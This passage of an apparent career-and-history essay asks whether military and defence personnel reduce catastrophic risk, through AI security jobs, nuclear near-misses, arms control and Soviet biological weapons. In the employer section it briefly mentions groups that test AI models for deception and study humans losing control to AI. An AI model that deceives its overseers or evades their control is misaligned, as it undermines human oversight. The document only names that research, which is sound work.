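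A lecturer who teaches, for illustration, 30 majors a year will have taught 300 after ten years. Some will later write requirements for AI systems or plan for a pandemic. Teaching reaches many future decision-makers at little expense, but it may take a decade to have any effect, and the effect is hard to measure. The armed forces also control much of the curriculum.

Fellowships can bring an officer close to decisions sooner. The American services lend some officers to members of Congress for about a year and then give them jobs that use the experience. A fellow can suggest questions for a hearing or help to draft an amendment, although the member decides whether to use them. After leaving the service, a former fellow could return to Congress as a regular staffer. 80,000 Hours describes a common path from a member's personal office to a committee, where staff are more involved in writing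 laws. The armed services committees oversee autonomous weapons and defence buying, and the appropriations committees control funding. These staff jobs nearly always go to people associated with the party that is hiring.

Research institutes also offer fellowships for veterans. The Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford University, lists 11 fellows in its *VFP Class of 2025-2026*. They include the head of a company that detects biological threats, a consultant with experience in chemical, biological and nuclear defence, and Nelson Rouleau, a retired Air Force colonel who helped write the 2022 National Defense Strategy. But Rouleau now runs a company that helps veterans prepare disability claims, and other fellows work on parks or local government. The fellowship gives veterans contacts and a respected affiliation, and they have to work out for themselves how to reduce catastrophic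 risk.

### AI jobs after service

The US military's SkillBridge programme lets service members spend up to their last 180 days of service with a civilian employer while the military keeps paying them. A commander has to approve the placement, and the services have set shorter limits for many people, especially senior officers. Britain's nearest equivalent, the Career Transition Partnership, offers advice, training and help with finding work. Personnel who have served at least 16 years can take up to 35 working days for this.

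A few AI organisations have advertised for people with a military or defence background. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wanted someone to work with the US government, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *US/National Security Specialist*. Palisade Research, which studies the danger of people losing control to AI systems, described a similar role in its *National Security Expert*. Security Level 5, which works on protecting advanced AI from hostile states, was hiring in November 2026, according to the board's *Senior Director, National Security*. The board's two listings are AI-written summaries, so applicants should check the details with the employer.

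| Employer | Yearly pay | Experience or duties |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | $150,000–$240,000 | At least six years' work, three of them in US intelligence or defence, and a prior security clearance |
| Palisade Research | $140,000–$180,000 | A background in intelligence, defence, regulation or academia preferred, but career changers welcome |
| Security Level 5 | $180,000–$280,000 | Building relationships with national security agencies and advising them |

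These employers mainly want people with contacts and knowledge of how government works. Palisade's head of policy once held a clearance but has little recent experience "inside the building". The new recruit would share Palisade's views with friends and former colleagues, and would need good judgment about when not to contact them. Such a person could get a warning about AI to the right official quickly, but would have no authority to make the official act on it.

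Three vacancies can't absorb many of the officers who leave each year, but security engineers have better prospects. 80,000 Hours' *AI security* reports shortages across the field, above all in infrastructure security, hardware and verifying that AI developers are keeping to an agreement. It says a national security background helps people understand what hostile states can do, but professional cybersecurity experience matters more. People can learn about AI later. An Army cyber officer is therefore much better placed for this work than an infantry officer with the same rank and clearance.

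### Rules on clearances, politics and later work

Applicants for an American security clearance need an agency or a contractor to sponsor them, and they normally have to be US citizens. The investigation often takes months, and longer for people who have lived abroad or have complicated finances. People who stop using a clearance can usually have it restored if less than two years have passed, but after that they will probably need a new investigation. Britain generally expects five years' residence for its Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, which gives access to the most sensitive material.

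American service members on active duty may vote and give money to candidates, but they can't campaign for them. Most civilian staff may campaign in their own time but can't run for office as a party's candidate. British regulars may join a party but not take an active part in its work. 80,000 Hours warns that even lawful donations to one party may later rule a person out of many jobs with the other.

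Americans with access to the most sensitive intelligence sign a lifelong agreement to submit relevant writing for government review. In 1980 the Supreme Court made Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, hand over his earnings from a book he had published without review, although the government did not claim in court that the book contained secrets. In Britain, the Official Secrets Act applies to people even after they leave their jobs.

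These rules make it harder for a former officer who joins an AI safety organisation to write about military AI. The Pentagon may have to review an article before publication, even if the article criticises the Pentagon. Reviewers are supposed to remove secrets and leave the criticism alone, but a delay of several months could mean the article comes out too late to inform a vote in Congress.

Rules on later employment are meant to stop officials from using public office to help a future employer. An American officer discussing a job with a contractor has to stay out of official matters that affect it. After leaving, she can never represent anyone before the government on a specific contract or case in which she was substantially involved. If she managed a contract worth more than $10 million, she generally can't take pay from that contractor for a year. Generals and admirals also may not lobby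 the Pentagon for one or two years after they leave. In Britain, former officers and officials may need permission for a new job, and the government can impose a wait or other conditions for up to two years.

These rules don't stop a colonel from treating a company leniently in the hope of a job that nobody has mentioned. They also deal mainly with contracts, so they may do little about a former official who persuades old colleagues that a whole class of weapons is safe.

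### A student, a captain and a colonel

An American computer science student who graduates at 22 and worries mostly about AI could become an Army officer straight away or work in computer security first. Either way, she would be a military AI specialist in her mid to late twenties. As an Army officer, she would need a few years of service before she could apply to be an AI officer, and then more time for the transfer and training. After three to five years in computer security, she could get a direct commission about six months after applying.

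The computer security job is the better choice for her. It teaches skills that AI employers are short of, and she can leave it if a more useful post comes up. Joining the Army first would make more sense if she had no good offers or badly wanted experience of leading people. A student who cares most about nuclear policy might instead look for a job in Congress, or try the civil service, as Gower advised.

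An officer with eight years' service is probably a captain of about 30 with a current clearance, and she meets Apollo's requirements if she served in the right field. But the American military pension normally takes 20 years to earn. If she leaves at eight, she keeps her retirement savings but gives up the pension, unless she moves to the reserves and completes the remaining years part-time. Reserve service may also keep her clearance active.

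An Army officer should apply for civilian jobs before she resigns. A good offer in AI security would be worth taking, particularly if she is a cyber officer. If she has no offers yet, becoming a 49B officer or taking a congressional fellowship would give her experience that employers can recognise, though the Army would probably expect more years of service in return.

A retiring colonel has a pension, so she can worry less about money. She has managed large organisations, and many of her contacts are still in their posts. Senior policy jobs like the one at Security Level 5 suit her better than a junior civil service post. US law has long made retired service members wait 180 days before taking a civilian job at the Pentagon unless they get a waiver. Because she isn't a general, the broad ban on lobbying the Pentagon doesn't apply to her, but she still can't represent an employer on contracts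 she handled.

Someone who has just left a long defence career will find her contacts most useful in the first two or three years, before they retire or move to other jobs. Contractors know this and may offer her more money than a charity can. If she has spent 25 years buying trucks and knows very little about AI, she should take a few months to learn about it before asking old colleagues for their time.

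## Whether defence personnel have reduced nuclear danger

Armed forces have looked after nuclear weapons since 1945, so defence personnel have a longer record on this risk than on AI. The best-known examples are two Soviet officers, Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, who are each popularly credited with preventing nuclear war by staying calm. The historical evidence is less clear than these stories suggest, which matters for anyone who hopes to follow their example.

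### Arkhipov and the torpedo

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Bay for Cuba. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one of which had a nuclear warhead that the Americans did not know about. The captains had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if an American attack holed the hull, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents.

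On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships surrounded the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The United States had sent Moscow a notice that these explosions were harmless signals. The Soviet commanders say they never received it, but Peace News, a British campaigning paper, reports that B-59 did. Even a captain who had read the notice might have struggled to tell a practice charge from a real one. By then B-59's batteries were almost flat, the temperature in the compartments was 45 to 50°C, and men were fainting.

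The witnesses disagree about what happened next. The best-known account is from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board, and appears in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*. Orlov said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, couldn't reach the General Staff, lost his temper and ordered an officer to get the nuclear torpedo ready. By his account, Savitsky shouted that the war might already have started and that they would sink the Americans and die, but then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

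Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, told a different story in a 2012 interview summarised by the National Security Archive (2022). In his version, the danger came after B-59 had surfaced. Savitsky thought the Americans were attacking and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were only signalling. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

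Both stories may be true. Two more of B-59's officers, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, both remembered Savitsky ordering the torpedo readied while the submarine was under water and then changing his mind, according to Peace News's summary of the historian Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*. In Plokhy's account, Savitsky gave the order again on the surface, after an American aircraft had fired past the submarine and dropped blinding flares. The signal that Arkhipov saw was an American destroyer's apology for the aircraft's actions.

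None of these four witnesses saw the exchange on the conning tower. Arkhipov did, but he never mentioned his own part in his only known public account, a talk he gave in Moscow in 1997. In the talk, which appears in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead and firing more than 300 shells. He said a commander could have dived by instinct, and then nobody would have asked whether the plane was shooting at the submarine or past it. He was angry with the newspaper that had revealed the story two years earlier.

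The witnesses other than Arkhipov therefore agree that Savitsky called for the torpedo. They disagree about when and how often he did so, and about whether anyone began to carry out the order. Orlov said only that Savitsky consulted Arkhipov and a third officer. The popular version adds that the third officer agreed with Savitsky to fire and that Arkhipov alone refused his consent. Nobody can know whether one nuclear torpedo would have started a general war, but the risk was not small, because the torpedo could have destroyed an aircraft carrier while American forces were preparing to invade Cuba.

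Arkhipov deserves credit on almost any reading of events, but he was on that submarine by luck. He was chief of staff of the whole brigade and could have sailed on any of the four boats, and a captain on one of the others might also have needed calming. *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005) found that broken equipment and unreliable communications may have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once. Defence personnel had also created the danger. The Soviet navy sent out nuclear torpedoes with oral instructions, and the American navy harassed the submarines without knowing what they carried.

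### Petrov and the satellites

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow. His job was to judge whether warnings from a new satellite system were real. A siren sounded and a screen displayed a warning that the United States had launched a missile, with its reliability marked "highest". Warnings of four more launches followed, and the computers changed their message to "missile strike".

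Petrov doubted the alert for several reasons. Other operators told him they could see no missiles. He knew the system had flaws, and he was suspicious that such a clear alert had passed all 28 or 29 automatic checks. He also thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He rang the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction, then waited 23 minutes to find out whether he was right. He later put the odds that the alert was false at 50-50.

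The weather probably caused the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001) worked out in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* that the satellite, the sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base, a large American missile field in Montana, were in line when the alarm went off. High clouds there could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors, and each bright patch would have looked like a missile's exhaust.

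Even good sources disagree about what Petrov did with the warning. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) says that he decided not to report it to his superiors, but then describes his telephone call to them. The computers had probably already sent the alert to the General Staff automatically. So Petrov told his commanders that the warning was wrong rather than hiding it from them. This took some courage, because the system's designers were proud of having taken that judgement away from people.

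A different report from Petrov also probably would not have led straight to a launch. The Soviet Union had built its forces to survive an attack and then retaliate. Three more command centres, ending with the General Staff, stood between his post and any decision, and somebody at one of them would probably have spotted the error. If nobody had, Chatham House thinks the result could have been a preliminary command, which would have readied the system to receive a launch order. A launch would still have required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

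Even a preliminary command in the autumn of 1983 would have been dangerous, since both sides were nervous and the Americans might have noticed the preparations. Petrov believed that the other officers on the rota, all professional soldiers, would have raised the alarm. His opinion is almost the only evidence of what they would have done. The army reprimanded Petrov for mistakes in his logbook.

The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* pairs Petrov with an American, Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots. In November 1983, Perroots learned that some Soviet forces were on unusual alert during a NATO exercise and chose not to raise the American alert level. An American intelligence review board later praised the choice but attributed it to instinct, because he hadn't known how frightened the Soviet leaders were. Perroots could influence the alert level as part of his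 normal job as a senior intelligence officer.

Officers resolved other false alarms by following standard procedure. In November 1979 a training tape made American computers show a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the warning satellites, a standard step, and found no launches, as *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) recounts. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused more false warnings. Officers again found no sign of an attack, though bomber crews had started their engines. The official accounts differ on some details, as *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out.

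### Joining the launch chain in order to refuse

In *Being the person who doesn't launch nukes*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Michael Dickens (2022) briefly proposed a career plan of joining the military, getting into the chain of people who launch nuclear weapons, and not launching if the order comes. He guessed that such a person would have about a 99.99% chance of never doing anything important, but thought the plan might still be worthwhile because a nuclear war would be so bad.

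A commenter called Mauricio proposed limiting the aim to preventing a nuclear war started by a false alarm. He worried that a general plan to refuse launch orders might lead people to associate the movement with planned disloyalty and stop trusting its members who were serving honestly in government. He also argued that nuclear peace depends partly on each country believing that the others would retaliate. An American group known for placing secret refusers in missile crews could weaken that belief and make an attack more likely.

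Mauricio's version is much better, but it is hardly a special plan any more, because every warning officer is supposed to avoid acting on a false alarm. Arkhipov and Petrov hadn't joined up to disobey anyone, and both did what a good officer in their position should have done. The proposal now says only that careful people should take these jobs.

Gardiner, a Royal Navy officer, once hoped to prevent a nuclear launch as Arkhipov did, but in *EA Reflections on my Military Career* he calls the idea naive. Britain has long-range missiles and no nuclear torpedoes, and he doubts that a captain could fire a missile in a fit of temper. Even if a captain could launch one by mistake, an officer hoping to prevent it would have to be commanding that submarine in that captain's place on that day. He might instead be ashore with the boat's other crew, still a junior officer, or already in a desk job in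 London.

An American missile officer would face a different obstacle, because no single crew can stop a launch by refusing an order. Minuteman missiles are organised in squadrons of 50, each with five underground control centres, and any two centres can launch all 50 missiles. At least four of the five crews would have to refuse to prevent a launch.

The Air Force also tries to keep out people who might refuse to launch. Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?* recounts that in 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course, and he had to leave the service after two years of appeals, according to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011). Hering hadn't said he would refuse a lawful order, and asking how to recognise one seems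 reasonable, since officers have a duty to refuse unlawful orders.

Another former lieutenant, Steve Jonak, told The Kirkwood Call, in *They did what* (2011), that missile trainees had to sign a statement at the start of the course promising to launch on a valid presidential order "to the best of my knowledge". He said a similar statement at the end of the course left those words out. This is one man's account in a school newspaper, but it fits with Hering's. New officers have typically trained for three to five months before their first real shift, going by the figures in *Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (2016). Someone who planned to refuse would have to lie to instructors and colleagues throughout training and for years afterwards.

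### What one careful officer could expect to achieve

A post like Petrov's is more promising than one on a launch crew, because a warning officer can stop a mistake before anyone gives an order. The table shows the estimated chance that a careful person who spends three years in such a post prevents a nuclear war. All the inputs are illustrative. The last column shows how the estimate changes when one input moves from the bottom to the top of its range and the others stay at their central values.

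| Input | Central value | Range | Chance of preventing a war, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious false alarm happens in a given year | 2% | 0.5–10% | 0.4 to 7.5 |
| She is on duty at the time | 5% | 2–10% | 0.6 to 3 |
| She calls it false and her replacement would not have | 5% | 0.1–20% | 0.03 to 6 |
| Nobody else would have caught the mistake, and war would have followed | 1% | 0.1–5% | 0.15 to 7.5 |

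With the central values, the chance in one year is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.01, or one in two million. Over three years it is 1.5 in a million. If the war would have killed 100 million people, the expected number of lives saved is 150, so the low probability alone is not a reason to dismiss the idea.

The third input affects the result most. Varying it across its range changes the answer by a factor of 200, compared with 50 for the fourth input, 20 for the first and five for the second, which can be calculated from the duty rota. The third input could even be negative, if someone determined to prevent a war dismissed a true warning or made rivals doubt that her country would retaliate. It also has the least evidence behind it, since the only evidence in Petrov's case is his remark about his colleagues.

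These inputs may understate the risk from the system as a whole. They imply that false alarms at this post would cause a war with a probability of at most 0.02% a year (2% × 1%), even if every officer on the rota passed on every alarm. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled how the United States or Russia might mistake a false alarm for an attack. Their median estimate of the probability of war was 0.9% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. Multiplying the officer's chance by 45 to match their median gives about one in 15,000, which is close to Dickens's guess.

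None of these figures deserves much confidence. Barrett and colleagues note in *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks"* that there is little public data on false alarms. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineering professor, puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war from any cause at about 1% a year, give or take a factor of three. Because no such war has happened, he has to estimate the likelihood of each event in a sequence that could lead to one, a method he describes in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. RAND found that the American government didn't appear to have any consistently used method for assessing the risk of an accidental war.

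On the central values, the officer cuts the danger at her post by a quarter of one per cent for three years. Whatever the true risk is, an official who worked on the same warning system for ten years would match her by cutting it by less than a tenth of one per cent. After Petrov's false alarm, the Soviet Union apparently kept a second satellite watching the missile fields from another angle, so that sunlight could not cause a false alarm in both at once. Whoever got that change adopted probably reduced the danger far more than the most level-headed duty officer could.

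### Locks that need a code

Defence institutions have also made nuclear weapons safer in ways that don't depend on who is on duty. One is the permissive action link, a coded switch in a weapon's arming circuit. Without the code, the circuit stays open and the weapon can't produce a nuclear explosion. Later versions also disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. The switch protects against unauthorised use by a thief, an ally's army or a rogue officer, but not against a president ordering a launch because of a false alarm.

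Most of the early pressure for locks on nuclear weapons came from people outside the armed forces. Fred Iklé, an analyst at RAND, recommended them in 1958. In 1960, members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found American bombs on allied aircraft, guarded by little more than a lone American sentry. Engineers at Sandia, a contractor-run weapons laboratory, had a working lock to show them, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the American nuclear weapons in Europe.

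Many officers disliked locking nuclear weapons with codes, because a faulty lock or a late code could stop a launch that the president had ordered. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, later wrote that the Air Force had set the codes for Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code. In Britain, Royal Air Force crews armed their last nuclear bombs with a key like a bicycle lock's until 1998. The Royal Navy had rejected codes for its submarines in the 1960s, partly because it considered the suggestion that senior officers might disobey insulting.

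The history of locks on nuclear weapons therefore complicates the case for working from inside the defence establishment. Technical staff made the locks possible, but the officers who would have to use them were among the main obstacles. A president had to overrule those officers, and even then the locks spread slowly from weapons in Europe to missiles in America. An officer who argued for locks in the 1960s would have been useful because so few of her colleagues did.

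### Cutting up missiles and counting them

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left strategic nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, and many of the people who guarded them no longer received regular pay. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its own budget on securing and destroying the weapons. This became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme. Pentagon staff planned the projects and checked the results, contractors supplied equipment such as cranes and cutting machines, and local troops and workers did much of the dismantling.

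By 2013 the official tally for the former Soviet Union included:

- more than 7,600 strategic warheads deactivated
- over 900 intercontinental missiles destroyed
- almost 500 missile silos eliminated
- 155 bombers eliminated
- 33 ballistic missile submarines destroyed

"Deactivated" means workers took a warhead off its missile or bomber. Russia later dismantled many of these warheads, but nobody from the programme observed the dismantling. The destroyed submarines and silos are better evidence because American inspectors could see the pieces.

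Russia would have scrapped some of these weapons anyway, because they were old and a treaty required cuts. The programme probably made the most difference in the other three countries. They had sent all their warheads to Russia by the end of 1996, after political agreements that American money helped carry out. In 1994 a team of about 30 Americans spent several weeks at a factory in Kazakhstan packing roughly 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about two dozen bombs, and the US Air Force flew it to Tennessee.

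The programme also wasted money. It spent about $100 million on a Russian plant to destroy rocket fuel, and officials then learned that Russia had used the fuel to launch satellites. A Pentagon official could have saved most of that money by asking for regular inspections of the fuel stocks. Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013 and ended most of the remaining nuclear security work soon afterwards.

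Military teams also check whether countries comply with nuclear arms treaties. In 1988 the Pentagon set up an inspection agency, led by an Army general, to verify the treaty that banned American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles in three years. The New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Officers at the base told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked a missile, and their hosts uncovered its front end so the inspectors could count the warheads.

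Satellites can't count the warheads inside a missile's nose, so inspectors have to do it on site. The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START. The military personnel involved can't reduce either country's arsenal, but their inspections make the two rivals less suspicious of each other.

### The people who read the war plans

The strongest case of insiders reducing the arsenal itself began in 1981, when two young civilians in the Pentagon, Franklin Miller and Gil Klinger, compared the government's official guidance on nuclear targets with the plans that officers had written. The guidance called for some restraint, but the plans called for hitting as many targets as possible with as many weapons as possible, as fast as possible. With the defence secretary's backing, Miller and Klinger rewrote the guidance.

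Miller reviewed the targeting again seven years later, as a deputy assistant secretary. He found that planners had assigned several weapons to targets that needed only one, and concluded that the United States could halve the number of strategic weapons it supposedly required. Earlier civilians had seldom had enough access to the plans to check this. After his review, generals could not easily tell a president that cuts were impossible, though the review did not settle how many weapons to keep.

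General Lee Butler took command of America's nuclear bombers and missiles in January 1991 and went through the target list himself. By his own account, he cut it by about three-quarters. He also supported President Bush's decision that September to end the bombers' alert, which had lasted more than 30 years. Butler had the rank to do this, but the Soviet Union was also collapsing and the president wanted cuts. A predecessor with the same doubts in 1981 would probably have achieved much less.

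After retiring in 1994, Butler called for the abolition of nuclear weapons. In December 1996 he and another retired general, Andrew Goodpaster, argued for it in Washington, and about 60 retired generals and admirals from 17 countries signed a statement in support. They got a great deal of attention because it was hard to call them naive about deterrence. No nuclear-armed state adopted their programme. The United States still treated nuclear weapons as essential in 1997, and Butler largely withdrew from public campaigning within a few years.

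Butler had more effect on nuclear weapons in three years of command than in all his campaigning afterwards. That counts in favour of working inside the defence establishment, though it took him three decades in uniform to reach that position. Miller is the more useful example for most people. He was a civil servant who was reviewing war plans fairly early in his career and stayed long enough to review them a second time.

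### When the personnel failed

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber for what they thought was a routine transfer. Six of the missiles still had nuclear warheads. Both the crew that took the missiles out of storage and the crew that loaded them should have noticed. The navigator inspected only the missiles under one wing, which had no nuclear warheads. The bomber stood on the runway apron overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Louisiana, where a ground crew spotted the warheads.

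For about 36 hours nobody knew that six nuclear weapons were missing. A nuclear explosion was very unlikely, but the people holding the weapons didn't know to lock them up and guard them against theft. The Air Force removed several commanders. In 2008 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, forced out the Air Force's civilian and military heads after learning that it had also shipped nuclear missile parts to Taiwan by mistake.

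In January 2014, investigators looking into drug use found that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base were sharing answers to their monthly tests. By the end of the month they had implicated 92 officers, nearly half of the base's launch crews. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders treated anything below 100% as a failure and used the scores to decide promotions. Because of the cheating, a perfect score was not reliable evidence of what an officer knew.

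In response to the cheating, the Air Force dismissed nine commanders, changed the tests to pass/fail grading and offered missile crews extra pay. These were sensible reforms, but other officers had known about the cheating and said nothing. A safety system that punishes every small error gives people a reason to hide their mistakes, including serious ones.

These failures also show that one conscientious person is most likely to make a difference through routine checks. At Minot, the incident would have ended before take-off if the navigator had also checked the other wing. Chances to make such checks come up far more often than chances to refuse a launch.

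### After New START

American and Russian inspectors stopped visiting each other's bases in March 2020 because of COVID. The visits had not resumed when Russia suspended its part in the New START treaty in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. The two governments signed no agreement, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump said that he wanted experts to work on a new and better treaty.

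As of late 2026, no treaty limits the number of American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and neither side's inspectors have counted the other's warheads for more than six years. Each government can still watch silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but has to guess how many warheads a missile carries. China has never accepted such inspections and has been building up its arsenal quickly.

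Defence personnel still have some useful work to do now that New START has expired. A 1988 agreement under which the United States and Russia warn each other of missile tests is separate from the treaty and didn't expire with it. On the day the treaty lapsed, the American military command in Europe announced that senior American and Russian officers would start talking regularly again, after a break of more than four years. The officers can clear up misunderstandings, but they can't limit nuclear weapons without a political decision.

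Inspection skills may also disappear. An officer who first inspected a Russian base in 2019, at 30, is now 37 and has probably had several unrelated postings since. Someone could keep a small team trained and work out how to count warheads without revealing their design. That would save time if politicians ever reached another agreement, but she might spend ten years preparing for a treaty that is never signed.

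### Separating the personnel from the politics

The American stockpile fell from 22,217 warheads in late 1989 to 3,748 in September 2023, according to official figures. Presidents, treaties and the end of the Cold War explain most of the decline. It is hard to tell whether people like Miller and Butler made the cuts deeper or faster, or whether the cuts would have been the same without them.

Historians could judge how much credit reviewers deserve for cuts to the war plan by checking when the cuts were made. The reviewers deserve much of the credit if drafts show the number of targets falling after a review but before any change of president or treaty, and less if the number fell only after a political decision. Historians could do something similar for the locks on weapons by comparing how quickly each service fitted them after orders from the same president. Most of the documents needed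 for either comparison are still secret.

Safety inspections offer a cleaner test, because bases operate under the same national policy while commanders rotate on a fixed schedule. Researchers could check whether a base's error rate changes when a new commander arrives, and whether the same change occurs at that commander's next base. They would need honest error reports, which the Malmstrom case suggests are hard to get.

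The third number in the table, the chance that one officer would act differently from another, is the easiest to measure. Missile and warning crews already train in simulators, so an air force could show 100 duty officers what Petrov saw, with five launches reported at the highest reliability and nothing on the other sensors, without telling them it was a test of judgement. If 95 of them called it a false alarm, another officer in his place would probably have done so too, and a careful recruit would add very little. If only 40 did, who was on shift would matter a great deal, though the air force would do better to retrain the other 60 than to wait for another officer like Petrov.

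## Whether military biodefence has reduced or added to biological risk

Biodefence can require work with the pathogens it guards against, whereas an officer can secure a nuclear warhead without building another one. Scientists may have to test a vaccine against the live pathogen to learn whether it works, and the stock they keep for those tests could also supply a weapons programme.

### Telling a vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory

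Anthrax vaccine research can lead to very similar research that supports a weapon, as *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* points out. Soviet scientists did both kinds of research. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* reports that they began to make progress on a human vaccine in 1935, and that their livestock vaccine eventually cut cases in cattle and people about tenfold. The paper also infers from one feature of the vaccine that the Soviet Union had a matching weapon. That inference may well be right, but a suspicious analyst could make the same guess about purely defensive vaccine work in any country.

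The Biological Weapons Convention, the main treaty on the subject, bans making or keeping germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful uses. The same stock of germs can therefore be legal or illegal depending on its purpose. The convention has no inspectors. Its members are supposed to declare their biodefence programmes and high-security laboratories every year, but only about half do. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

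AI companies now have the same difficulty telling defensive research from offensive research. Anthropic reported that the chikungunya work it found was meant for a military research institute, but that alone doesn't show whether the institute wanted to develop a weapon or to understand what one might do.

Giving up biological weapons can also make defenders less sure what they are defending against. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2025) found that until shortly after 1969, the Pentagon planned for biological attack using its own up-to-date knowledge. Much of that knowledge presumably came from its weapons programme. Once the programme closed, anyone who wanted to know what an enemy could do had to rely on spies and defectors, or test it by experiment.

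### Giving up the weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon ended American research on offensive biological weapons and ordered the stockpile destroyed. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts that Nixon was under pressure at the time over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. He signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

Melvin Laird, the US defence secretary, had asked for the review that led to the decision to give up biological weapons, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of producing them. The Army destroyed its stocks over the next few years. This may be the biggest reduction in biological danger that any defence ministry has made, and Laird, a politician, did more to bring it about than the officers who advised him.

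Despite the American renunciation of biological weapons, a CIA scientist kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, which the Senate found out about in 1975. Soviet officials suspected that the whole renunciation was a trick. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, has argued that American double agents encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports of a continuing secret programme. The evidence for his claim is thin, but if he is right, an American intelligence operation helped to undo the benefit of the renunciation.

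### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union, one of the three governments responsible for keeping the convention's official documents, broke the convention on an enormous scale. From the early 1970s it ran much of its weapons research through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and other civilian products. Generals headed Biopreparat and the defence ministry set its requirements. By the late 1980s it employed more than 30,000 people, according to its former deputy director. Most of its institutes did some real civilian work, which made the cover story more convincing. The armed forces also kept their own closed laboratories.

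One of these, Compound 19, was in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. In the spring of 1979 workers there removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, and nobody replaced it before the machines started again. Anthrax spores drifted over a ceramics factory and beyond. The Soviet count was 96 cases and 66 deaths, but *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives a witness-based figure of about 105 deaths and mentions one article that claimed as many as a thousand. Nobody can settle the number, because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

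Officials blamed contaminated meat, and for years some eminent Western scientists found this plausible. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Two years later an American and Russian team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson published a map of where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from Compound 19, and farm animals had died further along the same line.

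*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes Sverdlovsk as the only well-documented accident in a state weapons programme since the convention took effect, but considers it nearly certain that there were others. Earlier, in 1971, smallpox infected ten people in the Kazakh town of Aralsk and killed three. A retired Soviet general later said that a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea had caused the outbreak, which other Russian officials dispute. The Aralsk outbreak is more worrying than Sverdlovsk in one respect, because smallpox spreads from person to person and anthrax hardly ever does. Health workers had to quarantine the town and vaccinate tens of thousands of people to stop it.

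### Two scientists who talked

Western governments had suspected for years that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, but they did not know its size. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain while on business in Paris. His questioners included Christopher Davis, a Royal Navy doctor in defence intelligence, and David Kelly, a scientist from Porton Down. They had to judge whether his account was true, and could do so only because they knew the science.

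Britain and the United States raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts had cleaned up the sites and gave evasive answers. But at a virus institute in Siberia, a technician told Kelly that the laboratory had been working with smallpox, which senior staff hurriedly denied. The world had eradicated smallpox by 1980, and the institute had no permission to hold the virus.

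Ken Alibek, an army colonel and doctor, was the deputy director quoted above. He had run an anthrax weapons plant in Kazakhstan before his promotion, and he moved to the United States in 1992. He confirmed most of Pasechnik's account and added a great deal about how the organisation worked. Nobody seriously doubts the outline of his account, but specialists doubt some of his more dramatic claims about new weapons. He later made a living partly from biodefence, which gave him a reason to emphasise the threat.

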